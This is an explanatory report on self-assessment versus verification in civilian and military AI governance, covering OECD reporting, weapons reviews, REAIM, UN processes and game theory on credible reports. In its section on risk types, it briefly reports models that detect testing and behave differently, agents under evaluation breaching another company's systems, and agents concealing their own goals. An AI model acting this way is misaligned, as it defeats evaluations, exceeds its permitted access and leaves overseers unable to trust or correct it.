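# Self-assessment by states and organisations as a tool for international peace and security in AI

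## What self-assessment is and how it differs from verification

In international peace and security, self-assessment means that a state or organisation examines its own activities, risks or capacities against a set list of questions or criteria. It may keep the result private or share it. Governments have long used the method for epidemic preparedness, civil aviation and nuclear safety. In the 2020s diplomats and researchers began to apply it to military AI, which armed forces develop or use in weapons, intelligence, planning, logistics and command. They also apply it to civilian AI, which companies and universities build for other purposes but which others can misuse, and which can unsettle relations between states. The usual alternative is verification, in which someone independent of the state or organisation gathers and judges the evidence on whether it keeps an agreed rule.

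### Two questionnaires

In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, launched the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy states, opened a reporting scheme based on that code, in which AI companies fill in a questionnaire. The first questions in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* ask how a company defines and classifies AI risks, looks for vulnerabilities and misuse, and tests a model before it leaves development. They also ask whether the company learns from incident reports, including those of other organisations.

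A company that has never written down the information a self-assessment requires in one place has to find out who inside it knows the answers. According to the OECD's *Shaping trustworthy AI*, participants valued the exercise for internal coordination, for benchmarking and for clarifying who was responsible for what. These self-reported benefits concern how participants organise themselves and do not show whether their models became any safer.

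A self-assessment shows outsiders what a company is willing to state publicly under its own name. The OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* requires a company to answer every question and attest that the answers are true to the best of its knowledge. The OECD then publishes the submission in full. Its staff check that the company comes from an eligible jurisdiction, that no answer is missing and that the links work, but they do not check the substance of the answers. A reader can therefore compare two companies' answers without knowing whether either is accurate.

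Argüello (2026), writing for the NPSGLOBAL Foundation, warns that states without shared concepts and basic governance capacities may not fully understand the AI systems they are buying, or what failed when something goes wrong. The brief, *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, has an annex of five governance questions for a state to ask before signing a military AI contract, and its main themes include due diligence on purchases, the ability to audit a system, communication about incidents and secure decommissioning. A defence ministry that works through such questions might discover that it cannot inspect the product without the vendor's consent, or that nobody has decided what to tell a neighbouring country after a malfunction.

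Outsiders normally see none of this, though a ministry sometimes shares a conclusion. At a 2025 conference of the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), a Dutch defence official explained that the Netherlands was starting with AI in logistics and business operations because the ministry judged its data governance to be most mature there. Autonomous systems, intelligence analysis and military decision-making would come later (Afina and Mannsperger 2026, *Benchmark I*). This is useful for other governments to know, but they have to take the ministry's judgement on trust.

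### A scale of outside scrutiny

Self-assessment, declaration, peer review and verification differ in who collects the evidence, who judges it, who sees the result, and what happens if the result is bad. People often use the terms loosely, as if they were stronger and weaker words for the same activity.

| Form | Who collects the evidence | Who judges it | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad result |
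|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | The assessed body | The assessed body | Its own leadership, and anyone the body or the scheme's rules include | Whatever the body decides to change |
| Declaration | The declaring party | Nobody at this stage, since it states facts and gives no grade | The other parties to the arrangement | Questions from the other parties |
| External evaluation | Outside experts, often relying on what the host shows them | The outside experts | The host, and the public if the host or the rules allow it | Recommendations, usually without a penalty |
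| Peer review | As in external evaluation, with states or companies of the same kind as the evaluators | The peers | The host and the peers, sometimes the public | Recommendations, and some loss of face |
| Verification | An independent body, or the other parties, with access or technical means of their own | That body or the parties | The parties to the rule | A finding of breach, and whatever the agreement provides for |

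A declaration differs from a self-assessment more in content than in authorship. A declaration makes a factual claim, such as "We operate twelve systems of this type", while a self-assessment makes a judgement, such as "Our control over these systems is adequate". An inspector can count the systems, but needs an agreed definition of "adequate" before testing the judgement. This is one reason nuclear safeguards, the best-known case of verification, start from declarations of material and facilities.

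External evaluation and verification both involve outsiders, but they differ in how far those outsiders depend on the party being assessed for evidence. The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly established in 2025, examined this dependence in civilian AI. It found that companies largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and that government experts mostly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Leading developers have also begun to hold back models that exceed certain risk thresholds, but they define those thresholds themselves. When a government expert reviews results that a company has selected, the process is much closer to self-assessment than the expert's official title suggests.

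Whether an assessment is mandatory is a separate question from who does the judging, and all four combinations exist. The OECD scheme is voluntary and self-judged. Self-assessment can also be a legal duty. Under the International Health Regulations, states must report on their capacities to the World Health Organization (WHO) every year, and they do so by scoring themselves. The WHO's external evaluation of the same capacities is voluntary, while nuclear safeguards inspections are both binding and outside-judged. Binding rules on AI would therefore not necessarily involve verification, since a law may only require the regulated party to fill in a form about itself.

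Some self-assessment falls between voluntary and mandatory. In the Pact for the Future, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 2024, states committed themselves to assess the risks of military applications of AI. That commitment is political and creates no treaty obligation. Joining the OECD scheme is voluntary, but a company that has joined must report at least every twelve months and answer requests for further information. If it fails to do so, gives inaccurate answers or acts inconsistently with them, the OECD may remove it from the public list. Removal is a mild sanction because being on the list doesn't certify anything.

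### One cycle, step by step

Suppose a defence ministry assesses a program that ranks incoming intelligence reports by urgency. Each step in this invented example raises a difficulty that real schemes have faced.

The ministry first sets the scope of the assessment by deciding which systems and activities to examine. A narrow scope can leave out the most consequential system. Dutch naval vessels, for example, carry the Goalkeeper, a close-in weapon that targets incoming missiles and operates largely autonomously. Afina and Mannsperger note that it runs on an optimisation algorithm, not AI, so a questionnaire about "AI systems" would miss it. The Panel also holds that evaluators should look at the deployed system as a whole, including its tools, environment and users. The ministry would therefore need to examine the analysts who read the ranked list and what they do with the reports at the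 bottom.

If the ministry writes its own questions, they will fit its circumstances, but nobody will be able to compare its answers with another ministry's. Almost anyone can answer yes to "do you test the system before use?", whereas "describe how you test it" is harder to answer without giving details, but the answers are also harder to tabulate. The OECD questionnaire uses both yes-or-no and open questions. Its revised version, the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0*, also marks which section suits which kind of organisation, because a firm that only deploys a model cannot say much about how another firm trained it.

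The ministry then gathers evidence: test records, incident logs, contracts and interviews with operators. The Panel lists several ways in which AI test results can mislead. A model may have memorised the answers during training, the test may be too easy to separate a capable model from a more capable one, and some models can detect that they are being tested and behave differently. An honest assessor may therefore report something false. Gathering evidence is also harder if the ministry bought its system, because the vendor owns much of the evidence.

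After gathering the evidence, the ministry gives a score or a written judgement. A score needs a rule for what each grade means, or one ministry could give "3 out of 5" where another would give "4". Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues similarly argue that if states want to regulate autonomous weapons by managing their risks, they need a shared approach to assessing those risks. They propose a qualitative framework, adapted from the one that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses.

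The next step is internal challenge, which is the easiest one for a hurried organisation to skip. Colleagues who neither bought nor run the program go through the scores, ask what supports each one and try to argue it down. Without them, the people who chose the system also grade it. This step also affects how much an attestation is worth, because a company that swears its answers are true "to the best of its knowledge" promises little if nobody looked very hard.

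The ministry then reports its findings, perhaps only to its minister, or perhaps to parliament, allies or the world. Finally, it assigns each weakness to someone with a budget and a deadline, and asks the same questions again later. No one inside or outside the ministry can tell whether the exercise changed anything until this second round.

### How the UN monitors risk

An international organisation faces the same choices when it assesses a risk across many countries. Eleonore Fournier-Tombs of UN University set out the options in *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk*, published in The Global Observatory in September 2025, shortly after the General Assembly created the panel. According to the article, UN bodies have typically monitored risk in one of four ways.

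In a global assessment, modelled on the IPCC, the UN both collects and analyses data for the whole world. The method makes standards uniform but can miss what is specific to one country.

The UN can also collect and analyse the data country by country. The Integrated Food Security Phase Classification does this for famine risk. It uses a five-level scale, and crossing a set level can trigger intervention. This approach makes countries comparable and gives the poorer ones help, but it is expensive and requires constant coordination with national agencies.

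Under national self-reporting, a national body collects and analyses the data. The UN then compiles the reports into a global view and may send questions back. Fournier-Tombs's examples are the WHO's monitoring of epidemic risk, a risk-assessment tool of the International Civil Aviation Organization, and the national self-assessments of nuclear risk at the International Atomic Energy Agency.

In the remaining arrangement, the UN gathers data and makes it public, and each country draws its own conclusions. The World Bank's climate data portal works this way.

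Fournier-Tombs describes both the advantages and the drawbacks of national self-reporting. It costs the UN less than assessing each country itself, and it provides varied data that the UN could hardly gather alone. National bodies know their own laws and needs, can adapt global guidelines to local conditions, and take ownership of assessments they carry out themselves. However, the quality and thoroughness of reports differ between countries, and countries apply the method differently, which makes the results harder to combine. Reports also arrive late or incomplete because of bureaucracy or low priority. The approach therefore needs strong central oversight.

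That list of weaknesses covers failures of capacity and attention but omits deliberate misreporting. The omission may do little harm for many of the risks that UN bodies monitor, such as drought, because a government gains little by misleading others about its exposure to them. But armed forces have reasons to hide weaknesses, and sometimes strengths, from adversaries, so the record of self-reporting in other fields applies only partly to military AI.

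Fournier-Tombs advised the new panel to begin with a global assessment and later expand into country-level work, either by outside observatories or through national self-evaluation. The panel's first report, in July 2026, was a global synthesis of existing research, and its next annual report is to inform a UN dialogue in New York in May 2027. The General Assembly resolution that created the panel limits its work to the non-military domain, so even if it later asks states to report on themselves, it will not ask about their armed forces.

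### Which risks a self-assessment should cover

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA) ran a joint project on the dangers of civilian AI, which consulted more than 200 experts. The project's final report, *Addressing the Risks that Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security* (Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, 2025), sorts risks by how the technology leads to harm. Its division into misuse, accidental and structural risk comes from a 2019 article by Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe.

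Misuse risk is the possibility that someone intentionally uses a technology in a way that its creators did not intend and would find undesirable or harmful. DJI, the leading maker of commercial drones, states that it opposes any weaponisation of its products, but combatants have used them on a massive scale, especially in the war in Ukraine. Even a sincere self-assessment by DJI would have described its policy accurately but given readers little information about how its drones were used in combat. Companies can still address misuse at the design stage, and UNODA's *Handbook on Responsible Innovation in AI for International Peace and Security* (2025) aims to help AI practitioners evaluate and reduce the risk during product development.

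Accidental risk is the possibility that an AI system used as intended has unintended harmful effects, either because it fails or because it works as designed but has side effects. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating breached the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel concluded from this that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity practices. It also raised a graver concern, that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own. Self-assessment suits the first problem well, because an organisation can check its own security practices against a list. It is much harder for an organisation to report on goals that a system may conceal from it.

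Structural risk arises from how AI progress affects economies, societies and the balance of power, even if every system works as intended. Boulanin and colleagues describe how the countries best placed to exploit advanced AI could pull ahead in science and use that lead to modernise their arsenals, which is why some observers see the pursuit of human-level AI as central to great-power competition. No single company or ministry causes such a race, and none will find it by examining its own systems. A questionnaire can include questions about it, but the answers depend on the combined decisions of many organisations.

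The SIPRI report concludes that self-governance by the AI community will not be enough, because managing these risks is a collective action problem that requires governments to set minimum standards. Smaller companies told the project that concerns about dual use, meaning harmful second uses of a peaceful product, were rarely a top priority. This is a reason not to let companies decide whether and how to assess themselves, but a much weaker reason to reject self-assessment altogether, since a government could require it of everyone on the same terms.

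### Three purposes

Arguments about self-assessment often go wrong because the two sides have different purposes in mind, and evidence that it serves one purpose does little to show whether it serves another.

One purpose of self-assessment is to learn about oneself. It succeeds if the assessor learns something it did not know and acts on it, even if no outsider believes or sees the result. The *Reporting Framework* page of Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications describes the OECD questionnaire as a mechanism for internal capacity-building and coordination as well as a transparency tool. Singapore made a related argument at the UNIDIR conference, saying that states need the knowledge and the people to judge the opportunities and risks of military AI for themselves instead of relying on conclusions from abroad.

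To reassure others, a self-assessment must also reach them, and they need some reason to think that a state with something to hide would have reported differently. Diplomats call agreed steps of this sort confidence-building measures. An annual exchange of information, for example, is meant to reduce suspicion without limiting anyone's arms. Puscas (2023), in *AI and International Security*, a UNIDIR study, surveyed the risks of AI as groundwork for such measures. Reassurance can also conflict with learning. A frank self-assessment lists weaknesses, and a ministry that expects rivals to read the list will be tempted to shorten it. A scheme may have to choose between the two aims, or let states keep a candid version private and share a less detailed one.

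Detecting violations is the most demanding purpose, and self-assessment alone is unreliable for it, however good the questions, because the violator writes the report. It can still help if others check it, since a false statement on record gives them a specific claim to test and, if they disprove it, to hold against whoever made it. The OECD may remove a company from its list for inaccurate answers, but its own staff do not examine the substance of those answers, so a journalist, regulator, competitor or employee would have to discover the inaccuracy.

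## What governments are asked to assess about their military AI, and what they will accept

Governments' written record on military AI consists of a treaty article from 1977, several sets of voluntary guidelines, summit declarations, consultations and UN votes. It shows what states will endorse but very little about what their armed forces do. A government can vote for risk assessment at the UN and never carry one out. A government can also stay outside a treaty and still follow one of its rules, as the United States has done with the duty to review new weapons.

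### A duty to review, in private

That duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. A party that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but the Pentagon has required legal reviews of its weapons since 1974.

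Article 36 makes self-assessment a treaty obligation. The state picks the reviewers, decides what evidence they see and judges the result. It does not have to publish the review or disclose that it took place. If the lawyers object and the ministry drops the weapon, outsiders will probably never hear of it. Only a minority of the parties are known to have a standing review procedure.

Article 36 is hard to apply to AI. A missile that uses AI to find its target is plainly a weapon, but software that ranks possible targets for an officer only influences what the officer fires at. A ministry that reads "means or method of warfare" narrowly may never review that software. AI can also change after a review. Lawyers can review a rifle once because it stays the same, but a model that the vendor retrains six months after delivery may behave differently from the one they examined. Somebody has to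 decide how large a change calls for a new review.

### What the voluntary texts ask for

Most of the newer documents call for an assessment that goes beyond weapons and law. UNIDIR's 2024 *Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* give governments a sequence of steps for writing a strategy on AI in security and defence. Before drafting, a government would assess its regional and domestic politics, the international law that applies to it, technical standards, ethics, AI risks and other security risks. Later headings cover training data, purchases from foreign governments, incident records and stress tests. The guidelines also recommend mechanisms for oversight, verification and review, which the state would run itself as part of implementing its strategy.

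One of UNIDIR's steps for developing a national strategy is headed "To Publish or Not Publish?" UNIDIR does not prescribe an answer, but two of the benefits it expects from a strategy, public oversight and greater confidence among other states, depend on people outside the government being able to read it.

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and nearly 60 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. They agreed, among other things, to carry out legal reviews, to give each system an explicit and well-defined use, to test it throughout its life and to keep the ability to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. They also agreed to release appropriate information about how they carry out these measures. Each state decides what is appropriate, and no organisation collects or compares what they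 release.

A separate series of summits, Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), began in The Hague in 2023 and continued in Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026. The outcome document of the third summit, *Pathways to Action*, is the fullest statement so far of what governments are willing to be asked. REAIM (2026) invited states to "conduct" legal reviews of AI-enabled weapons, which many of them must do anyway, and to "maintain" audit trails and documentation, including ways to report incidents. It used weaker language for risk assessments before deployment, which states should "consider" and update regularly as systems and threats change.

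The passage in *Pathways to Action* on openness between states is even more cautious. It says that, where national security allows, states may voluntarily share information on their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of legal review and risk assessment. It does not mention sharing the results of an assessment, so a government could tell its neighbours in detail how it assesses risk without disclosing any of the risks it had found. Sharing the method is still useful, because a neighbour can judge whether it is serious and ask why a step is missing.

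### The ministries' own toolkits

Some defence ministries have turned such principles into working documents for the people who buy and build AI systems. These documents differ a good deal in legal force.

In the United States, the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI in 2020, and its chief AI office published a Responsible AI Toolkit in 2023 as guidance for program managers. The toolkit drew on earlier worksheets from the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology. A separate order on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023, required senior officials to review certain systems before development and again before fielding. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy that treats slow adoption as a greater danger than imperfect alignment. Program managers can stop using the toolkit without anyone repealing it,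 so it may no longer have much influence even if it remains available.

Britain's equivalent, JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, has firmer standing because it is a directive that Ministry of Defence staff have had to follow since November 2024. It provides for ethical risk assessment of AI projects and for senior officers responsible for AI across the ministry's main organisations. As internal rules, it creates no obligation towards other states.

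NATO's members agreed six principles of responsible use in 2021, including lawfulness, traceability and the ability to disengage a system, and kept them when they revised the alliance's AI strategy in 2024. A NATO review board has worked on tools for applying them. The commitments are political, and each ally remains in charge of its own forces.

### One system, five questions

The worksheets that the Defense Innovation Unit published with *Responsible AI Guidelines in Practice* in 2021 show what such an assessment involves. They contain five questions for the planning stage. Suppose an army wants to buy software that scans drone video and intercepted signals and recommends targets to officers, who accept or reject each one.

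The planners must first say whether they have defined the task, a measure of performance and a baseline. "Recommend targets" is too vague to measure. A better definition would specify the share of recommended objects that are actually military, compared with the share that human analysts achieve in the same time. Somebody would have to find out afterwards what the objects were, which is often impossible in war. The army would also need to have measured its analysts' performance to have a baseline for the software.

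Planners have to establish who owns the data, where it came from and whether it suits the purpose. The vendor may have trained the model on desert footage, while the army expects to fight in towns. Without access to the training data, planners can only repeat the vendor's assurances.

The worksheets next require the names of the users, the other people affected and the official responsible for the mission. A ministry that answers honestly may find that no one has clearly accepted responsibility for a bad recommendation. If the procurement office owns the contract, an intelligence unit runs the software and a brigade commander approves the strikes, each may assume that one of the others is responsible.

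The next step is to estimate how likely harm is and how bad it would be. Suppose one recommendation in 20 is wrong and officers catch half of the errors. At 10 recommendations a day, one wrong target gets through every four days. At 200 a day, five get through every day, even if officers still catch half with much less time for each decision. The software is equally accurate in both cases, so an assessment that reports only accuracy would miss the twentyfold increase in wrong targets.

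Finally, the planners must have a way to identify errors and withdraw the system. This depends partly on staffing, because the army has no fallback if the analysts have moved to other work by the time the software fails.

A full set of answers to the five planning questions gives a senior official better grounds for deciding whether the army should buy a system, provided that the people who filled in the worksheet were free to record unfavourable findings. The official must still make that decision. None of the questions settles whether a particular strike would be lawful, which remains a matter for legal review and for the commander.

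### What buyers put first

In 2025 UNIDIR ran an exercise that forced participants to choose between such safeguards. It was part of five regional consultations, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York, held before the A Coruña summit. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* describes the consultations in detail. Participants played officials of a state in an escalating conflict who had two months to buy three AI systems: electronic warfare equipment to disrupt an enemy's signals, a swarm of uncrewed vehicles for surveillance, and software to support commanders' decisions, including decisions to use force.

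For each purchase, UNIDIR offered ten measures, and each participant voted for three. The measures included repeated legal reviews, repeated performance reviews, and regular audits by an independent third party. Others gave the buyer control of maintenance or of decommissioning. The buyer could also demand all the information from before deployment, such as training data and test results, or technical arrangements for digital forensics after an incident. The supplier could accept responsibility for the system's reliability throughout its life, disclose vulnerabilities it found after the sale, or keep a backdoor to monitor the system for vulnerabilities.

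| Region | Top choice for electronic warfare | Top choice for the surveillance swarm | Top choice for decision support | Share for independent review (in the same order) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Pre-deployment information, 20.7% | Supplier's responsibility for reliability, 22.7% | Supplier's responsibility for reliability, 20.9% | 2.2%, 4.5%, 2.3% |
| Asia-Pacific | Reliability and performance reviews, 18.9% each | Reliability, 23.9% | Disclosure of vulnerabilities, 20% | 0%, 0%, 1.1% |
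| Europe and North America | Legal reviews, 23.3% | Reliability, 18.8% | Digital forensics, 19.4% | 13.3%, 3.1%, 16.1% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Reliability, 29.2% | Legal reviews, 25% | Legal reviews, 18.5% | 8.3%, 0%, 11.1% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | Pre-deployment information and digital forensics, 18.2% each | Reliability, 22.7% | Legal reviews, 17.6% | 1.5%, 0%, 4.4% |

Each percentage is a measure's share of all the votes a region cast for that system. Everyone had three votes, each for a different measure, so a measure that every participant chose would get about 33%.

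The regions agreed most closely on decision support, where legal reviews took between 16.1% and 18.5% of the vote in every region. For electronic warfare, that share ranged from 3% to 23.3%. Participants evidently saw that software can raise legal questions without being a weapon, and Article 36 is least clear on this point. For the swarm, four of the five regions ranked the supplier's responsibility for reliability first.

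Independent review was unpopular almost everywhere. Participants thought it could provide expertise they lacked and help gain public trust, but they worried about confidentiality. Some suggested vetting the reviewer or giving the job to another government department or a parliamentary body. In the Islamabad consultation, several participants linked their preference for state control to the region's reliance on government laboratories and to fears of outside interference. Europeans and North Americans were more open to third parties, perhaps because their ministries already work closely with private contractors.

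Afina warns against treating these results as regional positions, and the voters included people from industry, universities and civil society as well as officials. Some groups were also very small. The Latin American percentages for electronic warfare are all multiples of one twenty-fourth, which suggests 24 votes, or eight people. Afina describes the electronic warfare votes as concentrating most consistently on pre-deployment information, control of maintenance and reliability, but the table shows no Latin American votes for pre-deployment information. If the five regions are weighted equally, reliability and performance reviews rank highest.

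A low rank also doesn't mean that participants rejected a measure. They had two fictional months and three votes, and several said that measures they hadn't chosen still mattered. However, the auditor in the exercise was one the buyer would hire and could dismiss. An inspector who answered to other states would raise the same worry about confidentiality much more strongly.

The exercise also showed that many buyers wanted the supplier to hand over maintenance completely, even though most of these same buyers said their states lacked the people and skills to maintain such advanced systems.

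### What states asked for, and why some would not sign

Outside the exercise, states wanted guidance on conducting national risk assessments and a framework for responsible procurement, particularly states in the Global South that expect to buy military AI from abroad. Participants also wanted a clearer account of the human role, for instance whether pressing a button counts as human involvement. They called for oversight and verification mechanisms to support implementation but did not agree on who would run them. UNIDIR's recommendations include a collection of use cases from conflict and peacetime that states and companies would submit voluntarily.

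States often gave reasons other than hostility to assessment for staying out of earlier REAIM documents. Some had no national policy on military AI and did not want to endorse an international text before they had one. Some saw the draft only at the summit, too late for their own approval procedures, and some governments had no ministry clearly in charge of the subject. States across several regions preferred to negotiate at the UN, where the rules of procedure are settled and every state has a seat.

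Some states also objected on principle. Several Latin American and Caribbean states feared that the Seoul document's reference to nuclear weapons could legitimise those weapons, and some wanted more emphasis on preventing harm. Participants also disagreed about the word "responsible". Some states thought an international text on responsible AI should discourage more lethal uses of force. Others thought a responsible government has to develop military AI, within the law, because of how wars are now fought. A common questionnaire can accommodate both views only by leaving out the question of whether a state should have the system at all.

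Some participants objected that a non-binding document lets each state implement as much or as little as it likes. But Afina reports signs of influence. Several African states developed or reviewed strategies during 2024 and 2025, and participants said the earlier consultations had encouraged this work. This is the account of people who chose to attend, and national AI strategies were becoming more common in those years for many other reasons.

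### Who signed at A Coruña

The summit's outcome disappointed its supporters. The United States and China declined to endorse the joint declaration. *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (Waldersee, 2026) reported that tension between Washington and its European allies had made some governments hesitant to sign joint agreements. On the day, 35 of the 85 states present signed, according to Dawn's printing of the same Reuters report. About 60 states had endorsed the Seoul document in 2024, including the United States but not China.

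More governments joined afterwards. The Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states, more than half of them European. Three of the 45, Britain, France and Pakistan, have nuclear weapons. The United States, China, Russia, India, Israel and North Korea are not on the list. Neither are Poland and the three Baltic states, which have urgent reasons to care about military technology.

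The drop from about 60 to 45 is not a measure of how many states assess their systems. The United States declined to sign a text that resembles much of its own earlier declaration, and its procedures did not change that day. But the absences matter for reassurance. A scheme that the two leading AI powers stay out of cannot persuade either of them that the other's military AI is under control, and theirs is the relationship that worries other states most.

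### The UN record

The UN addresses military AI on two tracks, one of which covers AI in the military domain as a whole. General Assembly resolution 79/239 opened this track in December 2024 and led to a 2025 report by the Secretary-General that compiled states' written views. These submissions are a modest form of self-description, because each government chose what to say about its policies and nobody tested the statements. Readers can still see which governments responded and which subjects they avoided.

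Resolution 80/58 then provided for informal exchanges in Geneva. UNIDIR (2026) scheduled its conference on AI, security and ethics for 18 and 19 June 2026, directly after them. UNIDIR's director, Robin Geiss, has called for coherence between the growing UN processes and REAIM. Small foreign ministries have a direct interest in such coherence, because the same one or two officials may have to cover every meeting. At REAIM in February, UNIDIR also launched a voluntary framework for companies that supply military AI.

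The other track is older and more contentious, and covers only autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Support is broad in the General Assembly, where a majority is enough. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 163 states in support of a resolution there (*163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). But Assembly resolutions do not bind states, and the negotiations have taken place mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus.

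At the CCW's Seventh Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented them. The parties instead gave their group of governmental experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will decide whether it is binding after the drafting is finished.

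That outcome is weaker than a treaty mandate but somewhat stronger than another round of talks, because the experts now have to produce a text. It also does not cover most military AI. The imagined target-recommendation software would not count as an autonomous weapon under a definition that requires the absence of human intervention, as long as an officer actually decides on each strike.

### National measures, a treaty, or one and then the other

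The governments that prefer voluntary national measures have serious arguments. The laws of war already bind armed forces whatever technology they use, and Article 36 already requires the states bound by it to review new weapons. Unlike any international body, national reviewers have access to classified designs and know how commanders will use a system. Voluntary standards can also change as fast as the technology, while a treaty may fix a definition that becomes obsolete within a few years. If the main military powers refused to join a treaty, it would mainly restrain the states that cause the least concern. Some participants in UNIDIR's consultations also saw possible humanitarian benefits, for instance from software that helps commanders distinguish civilians from combatants, if it proves reliable.

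Russia and the United States take this position for different reasons. The American delegation supported consensus-based work towards a non-binding instrument, as EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) records, while Russia's foreign ministry called restrictions or bans premature. Russia also contends that existing law already governs the technology. The United States weakened its case for voluntary norms by declining to endorse those proposed in A Coruña nine months earlier.

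Those who want a treaty reply that private review by each state is the problem, because two governments can examine the same weapon under the same law, reach opposite conclusions and never learn that they disagree. They also argue that the drafters of existing law did not have automated targeting in mind, so a conscientious reviewer may find no clear rule to apply. Jurist cites a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, which found that 98 states support or are open to negotiating a binding instrument. Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* that UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates at the review conference to include "clear prohibitions and restrictions". The International Committee of the Red Cross wants binding rules that preserve meaningful human control over the use of force.

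Advocates often point to the CCW's 1995 protocol on blinding laser weapons, which shows that states can restrict a weapon while the technology is still emerging. The protocol has no inspectors and leaves each party to apply the common rule itself. A treaty on autonomous weapons might well do the same. National legal reviews would then become more important, because reviewers would have a specific prohibition to test a system against.

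Other governments regard national measures as preparation for binding rules. The European Union backed an "ambitious negotiating mandate" at the review conference but left the legal form open, and the Swiss presidency defended the final compromise as a significant step forward. UNIDIR's consultations offer this approach some support, because states without a national position found it hard to endorse even a voluntary text, which suggests they would find a treaty harder. A ministry that has written down how it defines, tests and reviews its systems knows which binding terms it could accept.

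There is a risk that states will stop at voluntary measures. CCW members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years, and a government that opposes a treaty can cite its voluntary measures as proof that none is necessary. Stop Killer Robots criticised the November decision as a diluted mandate that delays prohibitions. Setting a date for deciding what follows the voluntary phase could help reduce this risk. The CCW compromise partly does this by requiring the experts to recommend a legal form by the end of their mandate. But the consensus rule will still apply, so any one of the 128 parties can again block agreement.

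### Proposals to build confidence

REAIM listed voluntary confidence-building measures for states: joint seminars and tabletop exercises, visits to facilities or centres of excellence, and crisis-communication arrangements to prevent unintended escalation. Confidence-building was a popular subject in UNIDIR's consultations, where participants from South Asia linked it to the lack of trust between nuclear-armed neighbours and to the fear that AI could speed up a conventional conflict until someone considered using nuclear weapons.

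In *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested that states mark autonomous vehicles so that others recognise them, keep such vehicles out of certain areas and agree on how they should behave when they meet. The last idea follows the 1972 agreement in which the United States and the Soviet Union set rules for encounters between their ships and aircraft at sea. Its advantage is that each side can see whether the other's vehicles keep their distance. Marking shows that a vehicle is autonomous but does not show how good its software is.

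In November 2024, US President Biden and Chinese President Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Unofficial contacts between the two countries also continue, including a dialogue on AI and international security between Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution. UNIDIR discussed the dialogue's work on confidence-building measures with the Tsinghua side at A Coruña.

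A proposal from September 2026 would add a US–China alert system. This would require less disclosure than a published assessment, because a government would have to speak only when something had gone wrong. But it would still depend on self-assessment. Before officials could warn the other government, they would have to notice that an AI system had malfunctioned, understand roughly what it did and have the authority to send the warning. The other government might doubt an honest warning, because a state that had launched a deliberate attack would have reason to call it a malfunction. Evidence the sender had shared beforehand, such as its procedures for investigating incidents, could make the warning easier to judge but would not prove it true.

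Britain has since proposed a broader agreement. On 30 November 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 has an advantage over REAIM's list of signatories because the United States, China, Russia and India are all members. It also works by consensus. If Britain seeks to extend the compact to armed forces, independent checks are likely to meet the most resistance of the four elements, given how few votes outside review received even from people who were only playing the role of weapons buyers.

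## Game theory on when a self-report can be believed

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In simplified cases, it can show when a state with something to hide would report differently from one with nothing to hide.

In an invented example, a hundred states promise not to field a certain military AI system. Eighty keep the promise and twenty secretly break it. Each state knows whether it is complying, but the others know only the overall proportions, so they start out 80% confident that any given state complies.

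### Talk that costs nothing

Suppose every state sends its neighbours a one-line report that costs nothing and that nobody checks. Economists call this cheap talk. The 80 compliant states write "compliant", and so do the 20 violators, because they also want to avoid suspicion. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, then gives

P(complies | reports "compliant") = (0.8 × 1) / (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 1) = 0.8

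The 1s are the chances that a complier and a violator send this report. Because they are equal, the report leaves the neighbours exactly as confident as before. *Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) gives the general result that free messages cannot change the response if all senders prefer the same one, whatever the truth about them.

Cheap talk can be credible when interests overlap. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of a job applicant who would be miserable in a post beyond her ability. She describes her ability honestly, and the employer can believe her, because a mistake would hurt them both. If the harder job paid so well that she wanted it regardless, the employer could not rely on her word.

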